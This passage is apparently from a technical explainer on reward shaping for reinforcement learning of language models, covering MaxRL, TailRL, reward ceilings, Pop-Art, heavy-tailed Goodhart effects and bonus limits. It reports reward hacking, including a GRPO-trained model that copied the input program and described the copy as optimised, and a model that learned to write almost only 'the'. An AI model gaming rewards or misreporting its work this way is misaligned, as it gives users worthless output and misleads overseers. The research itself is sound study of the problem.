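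An older approach bases the weight on the size of the advantage and ignores rarity. Advantage-weighted regression, introduced in 2019, trains a policy to imitate its own past actions, weighting each by e raised to A/β, where A is the action's advantage and β controls how steeply the weights rise. Because the weights grow so fast, the method caps them. At β = 1, advantages of 3 and 6 give weights of about 20 and 403, and a cap of 20 makes them equal. The designer picks this cap, while the cap in MaxRL follows from the number of samples.

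### How much extra weight helps

Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, using 16 answers per problem. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO when the model had one attempt. The difference was larger when the model could try many times and a perfect checker picked out a correct answer. MaxRL's models then needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO's to do equally well.

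Which method does better also depends on how long training runs. When a 360-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same grade-school problems, GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook GRPO after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

A weight as steep as 1/p is not always best, however. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models on 25,000 programming problems with weights proportional to (1 − p)ᵃ⁻¹, in the table's notation, where a larger *a* favours harder problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the best fixed choice was *a* = 2, which makes a nearly hopeless problem count about twice as much as one the model solves half the time. With MaxRL and 16 samples, the nearly hopeless problem counts about seven times as much as the half-solved one. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the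 ordinary weight, *a* = 1, worked best.

They attribute this to noise. When success is rare, the update depends on one or two lucky answers and is a poor guide to what works in general. They calculate that, at an average solve rate of 0.5, *a* = 3 helps only if hard problems carry at least 2.25 times as much useful signal as the average problem. Their method lowers *a* as the model improves. With the smaller model, it reached its best accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weight did, and with the larger model, 2,000 steps earlier.

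### Treating every reward level as a pass mark

MaxRL needs a right-or-wrong reward. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to graded rewards by treating every reward level as a separate pass mark. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let p(τ) be the chance that an answer's reward exceeds τ. A reward of 0.7 passes every mark below 0.7, so the average reward is the area under the curve p(τ). Tail-Likelihood RL, or TailRL, maximises the area under its logarithm:

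$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Each reward level therefore has a weight of 1/p(τ), and using N samples limits that weight as before. With a right-or-wrong reward, every pass mark has the same success rate, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

For a group of samples, the answers above each pass mark share one unit of credit equally, and an answer's total is its credit summed over all the marks below its reward. Suppose 16 answers are attempts to speed up a program, and the reward is the number of times faster the new program runs, or 0 if it is wrong. Eleven are wrong, four are copies of the original, and one runs three times as fast. Five answers share the credit between 0 and 1, so each gets 0.2. The fast program gets all the credit between 1 and 3, which brings its total to 2.2. Subtracting the group's average credit gives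 the advantages in the last column.

| Answers | Reward | Reward minus mean | TailRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 wrong | 0 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| 4 copies | 1 | +0.56 | +0.01 |
| 1 faster program | 3 | +2.56 | +2.01 |

If training only subtracts the mean, the four copies have a combined advantage of 2.25, nearly as much as the faster program. GRPO divides every advantage by the same standard deviation, so their ratios don't change. With TailRL, the copies have almost no advantage. But in a group without a faster program, TailRL also reinforces copying.

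TailRL also makes an agent accept worse odds. Consider an agent that always takes a safe reward of 1 and could instead gamble for H with a chance q of success, earning 0 if it fails. Gambling slightly more often lowers its chance of earning at least 1, in proportion to 1 − q and with a weight of 1. It raises the chance of earning H, in proportion to q and with a weight of N, over a gap of H − 1. Gambling therefore begins to pay when

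$$q > \frac{1}{1+N(H-1)}.$$

When N = 1, the break-even chance is 1/H, the same as for average reward. When H = 2, it falls from 50% at N = 1 to 5.9% at N = 16. The agent then mixes the two options, because the weight on H shrinks as H becomes more common. If the gamble succeeds 10% of the time, the best mixture gambles on about a third of attempts, and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.74. This lower average is worth accepting if the user will keep the best of many attempts, but not if the user gets a single answer.

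The trade-off arises only because the agent can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed. If it could, it would always write the best answer under either objective. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise note that when the goal is to maximise the best of n answers under a single reward, there is always an optimal policy with no randomness.

### Weighting the pass marks

TailRL counts all pass marks equally before it applies 1/p. A designer might want some ranges of reward to count for more, using a positive weight w(τ) with a total of 1. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that this has the same effect as changing the rewards. Define

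$$F(t) = \int_0^t w(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Because w is positive, F strictly increases from 0 to 1, so it keeps the answers in the same order. Substituting u = F(τ) turns w(τ)dτ into du, so weighted TailRL on the rewards r is the same as unweighted TailRL on the rewards F(r). Doubling the weight on a range of rewards has the same effect as making that range twice as wide.

In the software task, the rewards 0, 1 and 10 form two ranges, of widths 1 and 9. Tripling the weight on the first range gives the same training as rewards of 0, 3 and 12 or, after dividing by 3, rewards of 0, 1 and 4. So a designer who has already chosen the reward sizes carefully gains nothing by also tuning the weights.

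Equal weights also involve a choice, because their effect depends on the units of the reward. A program that runs 8 times as fast as the original is 7 units above a copy on a scale of speed ratios, and 3 units above it on a scale that counts doublings. A program that runs twice as fast is 1 unit above a copy on both scales. The designer has to decide which scale reflects the value of extra speed.

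A single pass mark is the extreme case, because it makes all rewards above the mark equal, so the agent is indifferent between a barely acceptable answer and a perfect one. Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this with a model that draws a box around an object in a photograph, where the graded reward is the overlap with the correct box. The table shows the approximate share of images whose overlap exceeded each level.

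| Reward in training | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| The overlap itself (TailRL) | 78% | 63% | 39% |

### Speeding up programs

The clearest case of training that settles for a mediocre result comes from the same work. The researchers asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster with the same output. A program that failed to compile or failed any test earned 0. A correct one earned its speed-up over the original, so copying the original always earned exactly 1. The speed-up was measured on a simulated processor so that timing noise could not create false gains.

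Before training, 74.4% of the answers were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The researchers trained the model for 300 steps, one pass through the data, with 16 answers per program and three runs per method. They compared TailRL with GRPO and with RLOO, which scores each answer against the average of the others without dividing by the standard deviation.

GRPO and RLOO both learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their answers were correct, and their average reward settled just below 1. In one published example, each model's best answer out of 64 was an exact copy of the input, and the GRPO model added a note describing the copy as optimised. TailRL's model made more errors but reached an average reward of 2.92, and it was still improving when training stopped. On 878 unseen problems, the best of 1,024 answers was on average 7.7 times as fast as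 the original with TailRL, 0.98 times with GRPO and 0.96 times with RLOO.

An average of 2.92 is higher than the 1 earned by copying, so average reward did not favour copying in the long run. GRPO and RLOO still got stuck on it. At the start, wrong answers outnumbered faster ones by 35 to 1, and at most about 29% of groups of 16 would have contained a faster program. If correct answers that were no faster count as copies, the average attempt at a real rewrite would have beaten copying only if successful rewrites ran about 36 times as fast. The early updates therefore favoured copying, and the model soon almost stopped trying anything else.

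A simpler fix would be to reward only speed gained, so that a copy gets 0. This would remove the incentive to copy, but about 98% of the first answers would tie at zero, so the model would learn nothing from many groups. The experiment didn't test this fix, so it is unclear how much of TailRL's advantage it would match.

The speed-ups also need careful interpretation. In the published example, TailRL's best program ran 27 times as fast as the original, but it used the same algorithm and mainly replaced the routines for reading and writing text. Much of that gain probably came from lower fixed overhead, which matters less when the input is large. The untrained model's best answer to the same problem was already 5 times as fast as the original.

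### Learning from very rare successes

Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained small models to write a path through a maze on a 17 × 17 grid. Half of the reward depends on how close the path ends to the exit. The other half requires reaching the exit, and shrinks as the path gets longer than the shortest route. Only a shortest path earns the full reward of 1. They stopped an initial phase of supervised training at seven different points, which gave them starting models that found a shortest path between 0.012% and 0.83% of the time.

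TailRL, GRPO and RLOO all learned well from the better starting models. TailRL also learned from the weaker ones, but GRPO and RLOO did not reliably improve. A method that maximises the best of k answers improved from every starting model but found shortest paths less often than TailRL.

TailRL's results depended on the number of samples, as the formula suggests. Starting from a success rate of 0.024%, it barely improved with 4 paths per maze but learned the task with 16. With 4 paths, no reward level can have a weight above 4. There are also fewer successes to learn from, roughly one every four training steps at the start compared with one per step with 16 paths, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. GRPO and RLOO gained little even from larger groups.

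When good outcomes are common, the benefit shows up mainly over repeated attempts. In a task where a model must click the right spot on a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on a single try. But the TailRL model was at least as likely to succeed within 8 attempts as the RLOO model was within 1,024. The researchers ran each method once, and found a similar gap with a larger model.

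### When the highest scores are errors

A rare high reward may be given by mistake. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of its wrong answers. The checker then accepts about 1.1% of all answers, and 91% of those are wrong. With 16 samples, MaxRL gives this problem a weight of 14.7, about seven times the weight of a problem the model solves half the time, and most of that extra weight reinforces wrong answers.

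The MaxRL and TailRL experiments described so far largely avoid this danger because a program computed each reward from a known answer, a test suite or a simulator. Learned reward models are less reliable. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) studied using a reward model to pick the best of many answers. They did not train the language model, so their results apply to TailRL only indirectly, but choosing the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers is an extreme way of favouring rare high rewards.

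The experiments used three language models, four reward models, and mathematics and chemistry questions with checkable answers. As the number of answers grew from 1 to 1,024, the selected answer's reward-model score kept rising, but its accuracy rose at first and then typically fell. With more answers to choose from, the selection relied more on the very highest scores, where the reward model is most likely to overrate an answer.

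A gentler rule than picking the top score is to choose an answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Hsu and colleagues compare two versions. The exponential rule gives an answer with score r a weight of e raised to r/λ, which is also the solution to maximising reward under a KL penalty with coefficient λ. The linear rule gives it a weight of 1 + r/λ, which corresponds to a penalty that punishes large departures from the reference model more heavily. For λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times as likely under the linear rule. In their experiments, the exponential rule eventually lost accuracy, as picking the top score did. The linear rule avoided this loss but stopped improving early.

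Their method, Best-of-Tails, adjusts between the two rules for each prompt. It uses the top √N scores (32 out of 1,024) to estimate how crowded the scores are near the maximum. If high scores are scarce, it moves towards the exponential rule, which is better at picking out a rare good answer. If many answers score near the maximum, it moves towards the linear rule, because strongly favouring some of them over others would mostly reflect errors in the scores. Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case "heavy-tailed", which is different from heavy-tailed errors, where a few scores are very wrong. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear rule and avoided the late decline.

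This supports extra weight for rare high scores only under some conditions. The estimate uses only the reward model's scores, so it cannot distinguish a rare excellent answer from a rare overrated one. It is also noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and training groups often have only 8 or 16, so a developer could not simply reuse it to set TailRL's weights. Smaller groups lower the largest possible weight, which limits the damage from a rare error but limits the benefit from a rare success by the same factor. A ceiling on the reward has a similar drawback.

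GX-Chen and colleagues' proposal to train on several reward functions at once is also meant for imperfect rewards. If the functions are plausible versions of one uncertain reward, the policy does not commit to the answer that a single flawed model scores highest. But it can still settle on an answer that exploits an error if all the functions share that error.

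## Putting a ceiling on reward

An imperfect reward's highest scores are the most likely to be errors. A designer can limit the damage by putting a ceiling on the reward, so that an answer gains little or nothing by scoring above a certain level. The drawback is that an answer that really is better also gains little or nothing above that level.

### Hard clips and saturating functions

The simplest ceiling is a hard clip, which replaces every reward above a limit with the limit. With a limit of 4, rewards of 0, 1, 4 and 10 become 0, 1, 4 and 4. All outcomes at or above the limit now tie, so an agent that can already earn 4 has no reason to aim for 10. Many developers clip at both ends, which makes all losses beyond the lower limit tie as well.

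A saturating function keeps rising but flattens out as it approaches its limit. The usual choice is the logistic function, also called the sigmoid:

$$\sigma(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}.$$

A sigmoid turns a reward of 4 into 0.982 and a reward of 10 into 0.99995, just below its limit of 1. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 6 to 0.018, which a KL penalty or sampling noise can easily outweigh.

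Neither function is a positive scaling plus a constant, so either can reverse the order of two gambles or two policies. Clipping each step's reward is also different from clipping the return. If each step's reward is capped at 1, ten steps of 1 still add up to 10, so an agent can collect a large return from many small rewards.

### What the clipped Atari agents could not tell apart

The best-known ceiling comes from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which trained the same kind of agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), on seven Atari 2600 games. A DQN predicts the return of each action and mostly takes the one with the highest prediction. Its training steps grow with its prediction errors, so a learning rate that suits a game with small scores is far too high for a game with large ones. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*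 (2023), the highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball.

The DQN researchers therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. They warned that this could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer distinguish rewards of different sizes. Later DQN agents clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when all rewards are whole numbers.

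*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that in Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost earns up to 1,600, but an agent with clipped rewards gets 1 for either. Other things being equal, that agent prefers three pellets, worth 75 points, to a 1,600-point ghost. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes the clipped reward as only partially observable, since the agent gets the same number for a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000.

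An agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, because every reward is already between −1 and 1. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games, so the clipped agents did well overall. Clipping may work less well on other tasks.

### Rescaling instead of clipping

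van Hasselt and colleagues replaced the clip with Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It keeps a running mean *m* and standard deviation *d* of the returns that the network is learning to predict. The network learns the normalised return, and the agent multiplies the network's output by *d* and adds *m* before it uses the prediction.

Each change to *m* and *d* would shift all the predictions, so Pop-Art also corrects the weights *w* and the constant *b* in the network's last layer:

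$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{d}{d_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{d\,b + m - m_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{new}}}.$$

Suppose *m* = 0 and *d* = 10, and the network outputs 2 for some action, which gives a predicted return of 20. The agent then eats a ghost, which raises *m* to 50 and *d* to 100. The correction changes the output to −0.3, so the predicted return is still 100 × (−0.3) + 50 = 20. Without the correction, the old output of 2 would now give a predicted return of 250.

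van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games. With raw rewards, the typical size of a training update varied across games by a factor of more than a million. With clipping the factor was almost 10,000, and with Pop-Art it was less than 100, so one learning rate could serve nearly every game.

The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. It did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games, and its normalised score was 0.4% higher at the median and 34% higher on average. It did worse in Time Pilot, where it quickly shot the mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. This is partly because the discount factor of 0.99 gives little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

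Later results support rescaling. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent with Pop-Art learned all 57 games and reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. The baseline without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and stayed close to 0% without clipping. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards in Catch, a simple game, by 1,000. An ordinary A2C agent then scored 0.002 and one with Pop-Art scored 0.996. When the paper multiplied the rewards by 0.001 instead, both agents stayed near random play.

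A designer who wants a ceiling only to keep training stable can therefore rescale the rewards without losing anything. Rescaling does not help if the large rewards are wrong.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the law depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extreme. A proxy reward can be written as the true value plus an error, and this error is the gap.

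A random quantity X is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very high value falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Suppose a heavy-tailed quantity has a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x (for x above 1), and a light-tailed quantity has an e⁻ˣ chance. At x = 10, the chances are 1 in 1,000 and about 1 in 22,000. At x = 100, they are 1 in a million and less than 1 in 10⁴³. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed example, because a few extreme days can dominate a year's result.

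### The Catastrophic Goodhart theorem

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how heavy-tailed rewards affect training with a KL penalty. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward level M, however high, and any positive ε, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.

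The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c, and raise the total probability of answers that score above t to c/t. Scale down the probability of all other answers to make room. The favoured answers each score more than t, so together they contribute at least c to the average reward. With p for the probability of scoring above t under the reference model, the KL divergence is

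$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{p} + \Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-p}.$$

The second term goes to zero as t grows. The first term depends on how fast log(1/p) grows relative to t. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the first term goes to zero too. For the light tail e⁻ˣ, log(1/p) equals t, so the first term stays close to c. The table shows the divergence at c = 10 for the two example quantities.

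| Threshold t | Share of answers above t in the new policy | KL divergence, heavy tail 1/x³ | KL divergence, light tail e⁻ˣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the average reward rises from 1.5 to more than 16 in every row. In the last row, the policy matches the reference model on all but one answer in 100,000, and that answer scores over a million. If that score is an error, users get almost exactly the value they got before. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when true value is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny divergence can gain only a tiny amount of true value. They extend the result to language models, which write an answer one token at a time.

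The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow, in which case the true value could still improve. They also prove that if the true value and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

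Independence is a strong assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it for the case where value and error are both normally distributed. Let A be the variance of the true value, B the variance of the error and C their covariance. Among answers that score above a high mark s, the average true value is then about

$$\frac{A + C}{A + B + 2C}\; s.$$

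They prove this for A greater than B, where the factor is always positive, so higher scores still mean better answers. If the errors vary more than the value, the factor can be negative. With A = 1, B = 4 and C = −1.5, the expression is −0.25s, so the highest-scoring answers are worse than average even though neither the value nor the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence between value and error explains an earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that true quality eventually falls as training pushes a learned reward higher.

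### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, too little to make exploiting it worthwhile.

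The researchers had to create a heavy tail to produce the failure. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward that added a reward model's score, which stood for true value, to a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL penalty adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. By the end it wrote little besides "the", and its proxy reward had passed a billion.

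Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but training can lead a model away from ordinary text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write token sequences that raise an 8-billion-parameter reward model's score, whether or not the text makes sense. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier tail, and the score from a second reward model not used in training rose and then fell. A harsher penalty on large departures from the reference model kept the two scores rising together, which makes it an alternative to a ceiling.

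A ceiling works more directly, because a reward with an upper limit cannot be heavy-tailed. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to

$$R\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

With a ceiling of 10 in the example above, rewards run from 1 to 10, so a divergence of 0.0003 allows a gain of at most 0.11 instead of 15. The ceiling has to apply to the reward for each answer. Kwa and colleagues warn against squashing the average reward, because a few enormous scores can bring the average up to its limit, and the policy then does best by staying as close as possible to the reference model.

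### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, looked for the point at which a ceiling becomes necessary. They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, with PPO and a learned reward model. In several runs, the average proxy reward passed about 6.0 and kept rising while answer quality collapsed. They measured quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answer to one from the model before reinforcement learning.

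The number 6.0 means little outside that experiment. A reward model's predictions depend only on gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score would give an equally good reward model with a threshold of 106. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), avoids this by subtracting the score of a reference answer before applying the sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. At the start of training the two answers score about the same, so the reward is about 0.5, where the curve is steepest. Raising the centred score from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.011. Fu and colleagues averaged over ten reference answers per prompt by default, but using one worked about as well.

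They compared PAR with seven other methods and with plain PPO. The table gives win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The "best point" is the stage of training with the highest win rate on their own test set.

| Method | After one pass through the data | At the best point |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
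| Subtract the running mean, divide by the standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Reward model with a separate score for length (ODIN) | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Reward model trained to give smaller scores | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Reward model merged from five (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescale between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

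PAR prevented the collapse but did not produce a better model than plain PPO at its best, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. With PAR, however, a developer does not have to stop training at exactly the right moment. Over two passes through the data, PAR held its win rate while the win rates of the two closest competing methods fell. After one pass, PAR led the next-best method by 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment, slightly less than the 5 points claimed in the abstract.

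Clipping failed completely in this test, probably because its limits followed the running mean, so the ceiling rose with the scores.

Some of the benefit may come from steadier training. PPO relies on a critic, a second model that predicts returns, and very large rewards make its predictions unreliable. When Fu and colleagues switched to GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking even without a ceiling, and PAR did only slightly better late in training. The win rates also come from one small model and one judge. They show that a bounded reward can stabilize an unstable PPO run, but they are weaker evidence that it stops a capable agent from exploiting errors.

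### What a ceiling gives up

Some large rewards are real, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of an agent that trades stocks for profit. Clipping that agent's reward to a fixed range would remove any incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

Suppose one strategy earns 0.9 every day, and another earns 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest. The second strategy's true average is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. If the designer clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, the loss counts as −1 and the average becomes 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. This beats 0.9, so the agent picks the ruinous strategy.

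A designer worried about inflated scores can cap gains without capping losses. In the trading example, the second strategy then keeps its average of −9.01 and the agent avoids it. However, the cap still hides differences between gains above it. In the program-rewriting task, where copying the original earned 1, a cap of 1 would have given every faster program the same reward as a copy, and extra weight on rare outcomes could not have separated them.

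### A clip and a sigmoid on the same four outcomes

Suppose a program can fail, pass, be excellent or be spectacular, with rewards of 0, 1, 4 and 10. The hard clip limits rewards to 4. The sigmoid uses a passable program as its reference answer, so it first subtracts that program's reward of 1 from each reward.

| Outcome | Raw reward | Hard clip at 4 | Centred sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 0.269 |
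| Passable | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Excellent | 4 | 4 | 0.953 |
| Spectacular | 10 | 4 | 0.9999 |

The values matter because they determine which gambles are worth taking. The next table gives the break-even chance of success for three gambles, each of which either succeeds or ends in failure.

| Certain outcome | Gamble for | Raw reward | Hard clip at 4 | Centred sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passable | Excellent | 25% | 25% | 34% |
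| Passable | Spectacular | 10% | 25% | 32% |
| Excellent | Spectacular | 40% | 100% | 94% |

The clip leaves choices below its limit unchanged and removes any reason to risk an excellent program for a spectacular one. The sigmoid discourages that gamble almost as strongly, but because it already flattens out between 1 and 4, it also makes the agent more cautious about trying for an excellent program.

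The sigmoid's effect also depends on the units of the raw reward. Multiplying the raw rewards by 10 makes them 0, 10, 40 and 100, which the centred sigmoid maps to almost exactly 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The break-even chance for leaving a passable program then rises to 50% for either gamble. The clip avoids this problem if the designer also raises its limit to 40.

GRPO makes the difference between a tie and a near tie larger than it looks in the table. Suppose a group of eight contains six excellent programs and two spectacular ones. Under the clip, all eight tie and the group has no effect on the policy. Under the sigmoid, the rewards differ by only 0.047, but GRPO's normalisation removes the effect of the gap's size, so the spectacular programs get the same advantage as they would with raw rewards of 10 and 4. If a faulty test produced the two spectacular scores, the sigmoid would not weaken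 the push towards those programs in that group.

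## How large a bonus or penalty should be

A bonus for progress or good style has to be small enough that the agent doesn't neglect the main task to collect it. A penalty that enforces a rule has to exceed any reward the agent could gain by breaking the rule.

### The upper limit on a bonus

Suppose each step of an episode can earn a bonus between 0 and B, an episode lasts at most N steps, and the designer multiplies every bonus by a weight w. The bonuses then add between 0 and wBN to the return. Take an outcome X with main reward R_X and a worse outcome Y with main reward R_Y. In the worst case, X comes with no bonus and Y comes with all of it. X still has the higher return if

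$$R_X - R_Y > wBN.$$

If Δ is the smallest gap in main reward that the designer wants to protect, w must be less than Δ/(BN).

In the software task, a failed program earns 0, a passable one 1 and an excellent one 4, so the smallest gap is 1. Suppose the agent works for 20 steps and can earn a bonus of up to 1 per step for tidy code. The bonus weight w must then be less than 1/20 = 0.05. At w = 0.02, a perfectly tidy program that fails earns 0.4, which is less than the 1 earned by an untidy program that passes. If the agent could also lose up to 1 per step for untidy code, the bonus total could vary twice as much, and the limit on w would be 0.025.

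This weight keeps finished programs in the right order, but it may not do the same for policies. A policy that passes 90% of the time and never writes tidy code has an expected return of 0.9. A policy that passes 60% of the time and is always tidy has 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the agent prefers it. The inequality still applies, but R_X and R_Y are now expected main rewards, and their gap is only 0.3. To keep the bonus from outweighing a difference of 10 percentage points in the success rate, the designer would need w below 0.1/20 = 0.005.

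The rule also fails if the agent can collect the bonus for more steps than the designer assumed. Suppose the agent decides when to hand in its program and can work for up to 500 steps. At w = 0.02, it can earn 10 for tidying code that never works, more than the 4 for an excellent program. N therefore has to be the largest number of steps the agent can reach. With N = 500, the limit on w falls to 0.002, and the bonuses in a normal 20-step job add up to at most 0.04, which may be too little to affect what the agent learns.

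A designer can instead cap the total bonus per episode, or reward each achievement only once. (Potential-based shaping needs no limit, because its bonuses cancel.) *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the second rule to train a language model that manages a long-running assistant's memory. At each turn of a conversation, the model writes a new memory entry, merges a fact into an old one, or does nothing. An exam at the end of the session tests how well the stored entries support correct answers. An entry that helps with several exam questions receives its highest credit for any one of them, not the sum.

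A second model, the critic, also scores every operation between 0 and 1, and these scores serve as a bonus. For writes and merges, the bonus is the lowest score from that operation onwards. If three writes score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, their bonuses are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Raising the 0.9 to 1 would change none of the bonuses, but raising the 0.4 to 0.6 would increase the first two. Using sums instead of minimums lowered accuracy by 11.4 points, even after the researchers scaled both versions to the same average size. Using the minimum makes it harder for the agent to gain from one inflated score, but the agent would still get more bonuses in a longer episode.

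### Lowering the weight during training

When the weight is above the limit, the agent may prefer the wrong policy, but the same quantities bound how much it loses. Let J(π) be the expected main reward of a policy π and S(π) its expected bonus total before weighting, which lies between 0 and BN. Let π\* be the best policy for J, and π_w the best policy for J + wS. Then

$$J(\pi^*) \le J(\pi^*) + wS(\pi^*) \le J(\pi_w) + wS(\pi_w) \le J(\pi_w) + wBN.$$

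The middle step holds because π_w is the best policy for the combined reward. Training with the bonus therefore reduces the main reward by at most wBN. If bonuses can range from −B to B, the first step can also add up to wBN to the loss, and the bound becomes 2wBN.

Jia and colleagues prove the 2wBN bound and lower w from 1.2 to 0.2 over the first 70% of training. With B = 1 and at most 44 operations in an episode, the bound falls from 105.6 to 17.6. Episode rewards are on a scale of about 50, so the bound guarantees nothing at the start. The critic's scores are never negative, so the tighter bound, wBN, applies and halves the final figure to 8.8, which is still a large possible loss.

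The measured effect looks much smaller than the bound. Late in training, the critic's bonus made up 1.8% of the total size of all rewards, a figure Jia and colleagues consider more informative. But even a tiny bonus can dominate the advantages in a group whose main rewards tie, so a small share does not prove a small influence. Their training subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so it does not enlarge such differences.

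The bonus did help. The full method answered 77.5% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, and removing the critic lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Lowering w to zero would have removed the bias from the optimum, but the agent might still not have reached that optimum, because a large early bonus may already have led it into a habit it no longer departs from.

### The lower limit on a penalty

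A penalty meant to rule something out must exceed the most the agent could gain by accepting the penalty. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a short chain of states, where the goal is two steps from the start and an unsafe state is one step away. Each step has a reward of −1, and either state ends the episode. The total reward is −2 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the unsafe state, so the agent prefers the unsafe state. If the reward for entering the unsafe state is −2 instead, the agent is indifferent, and if it is below −2, the agent heads for the goal.

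Their general limit for the reward on entering an unsafe state is

$$(R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C},$$

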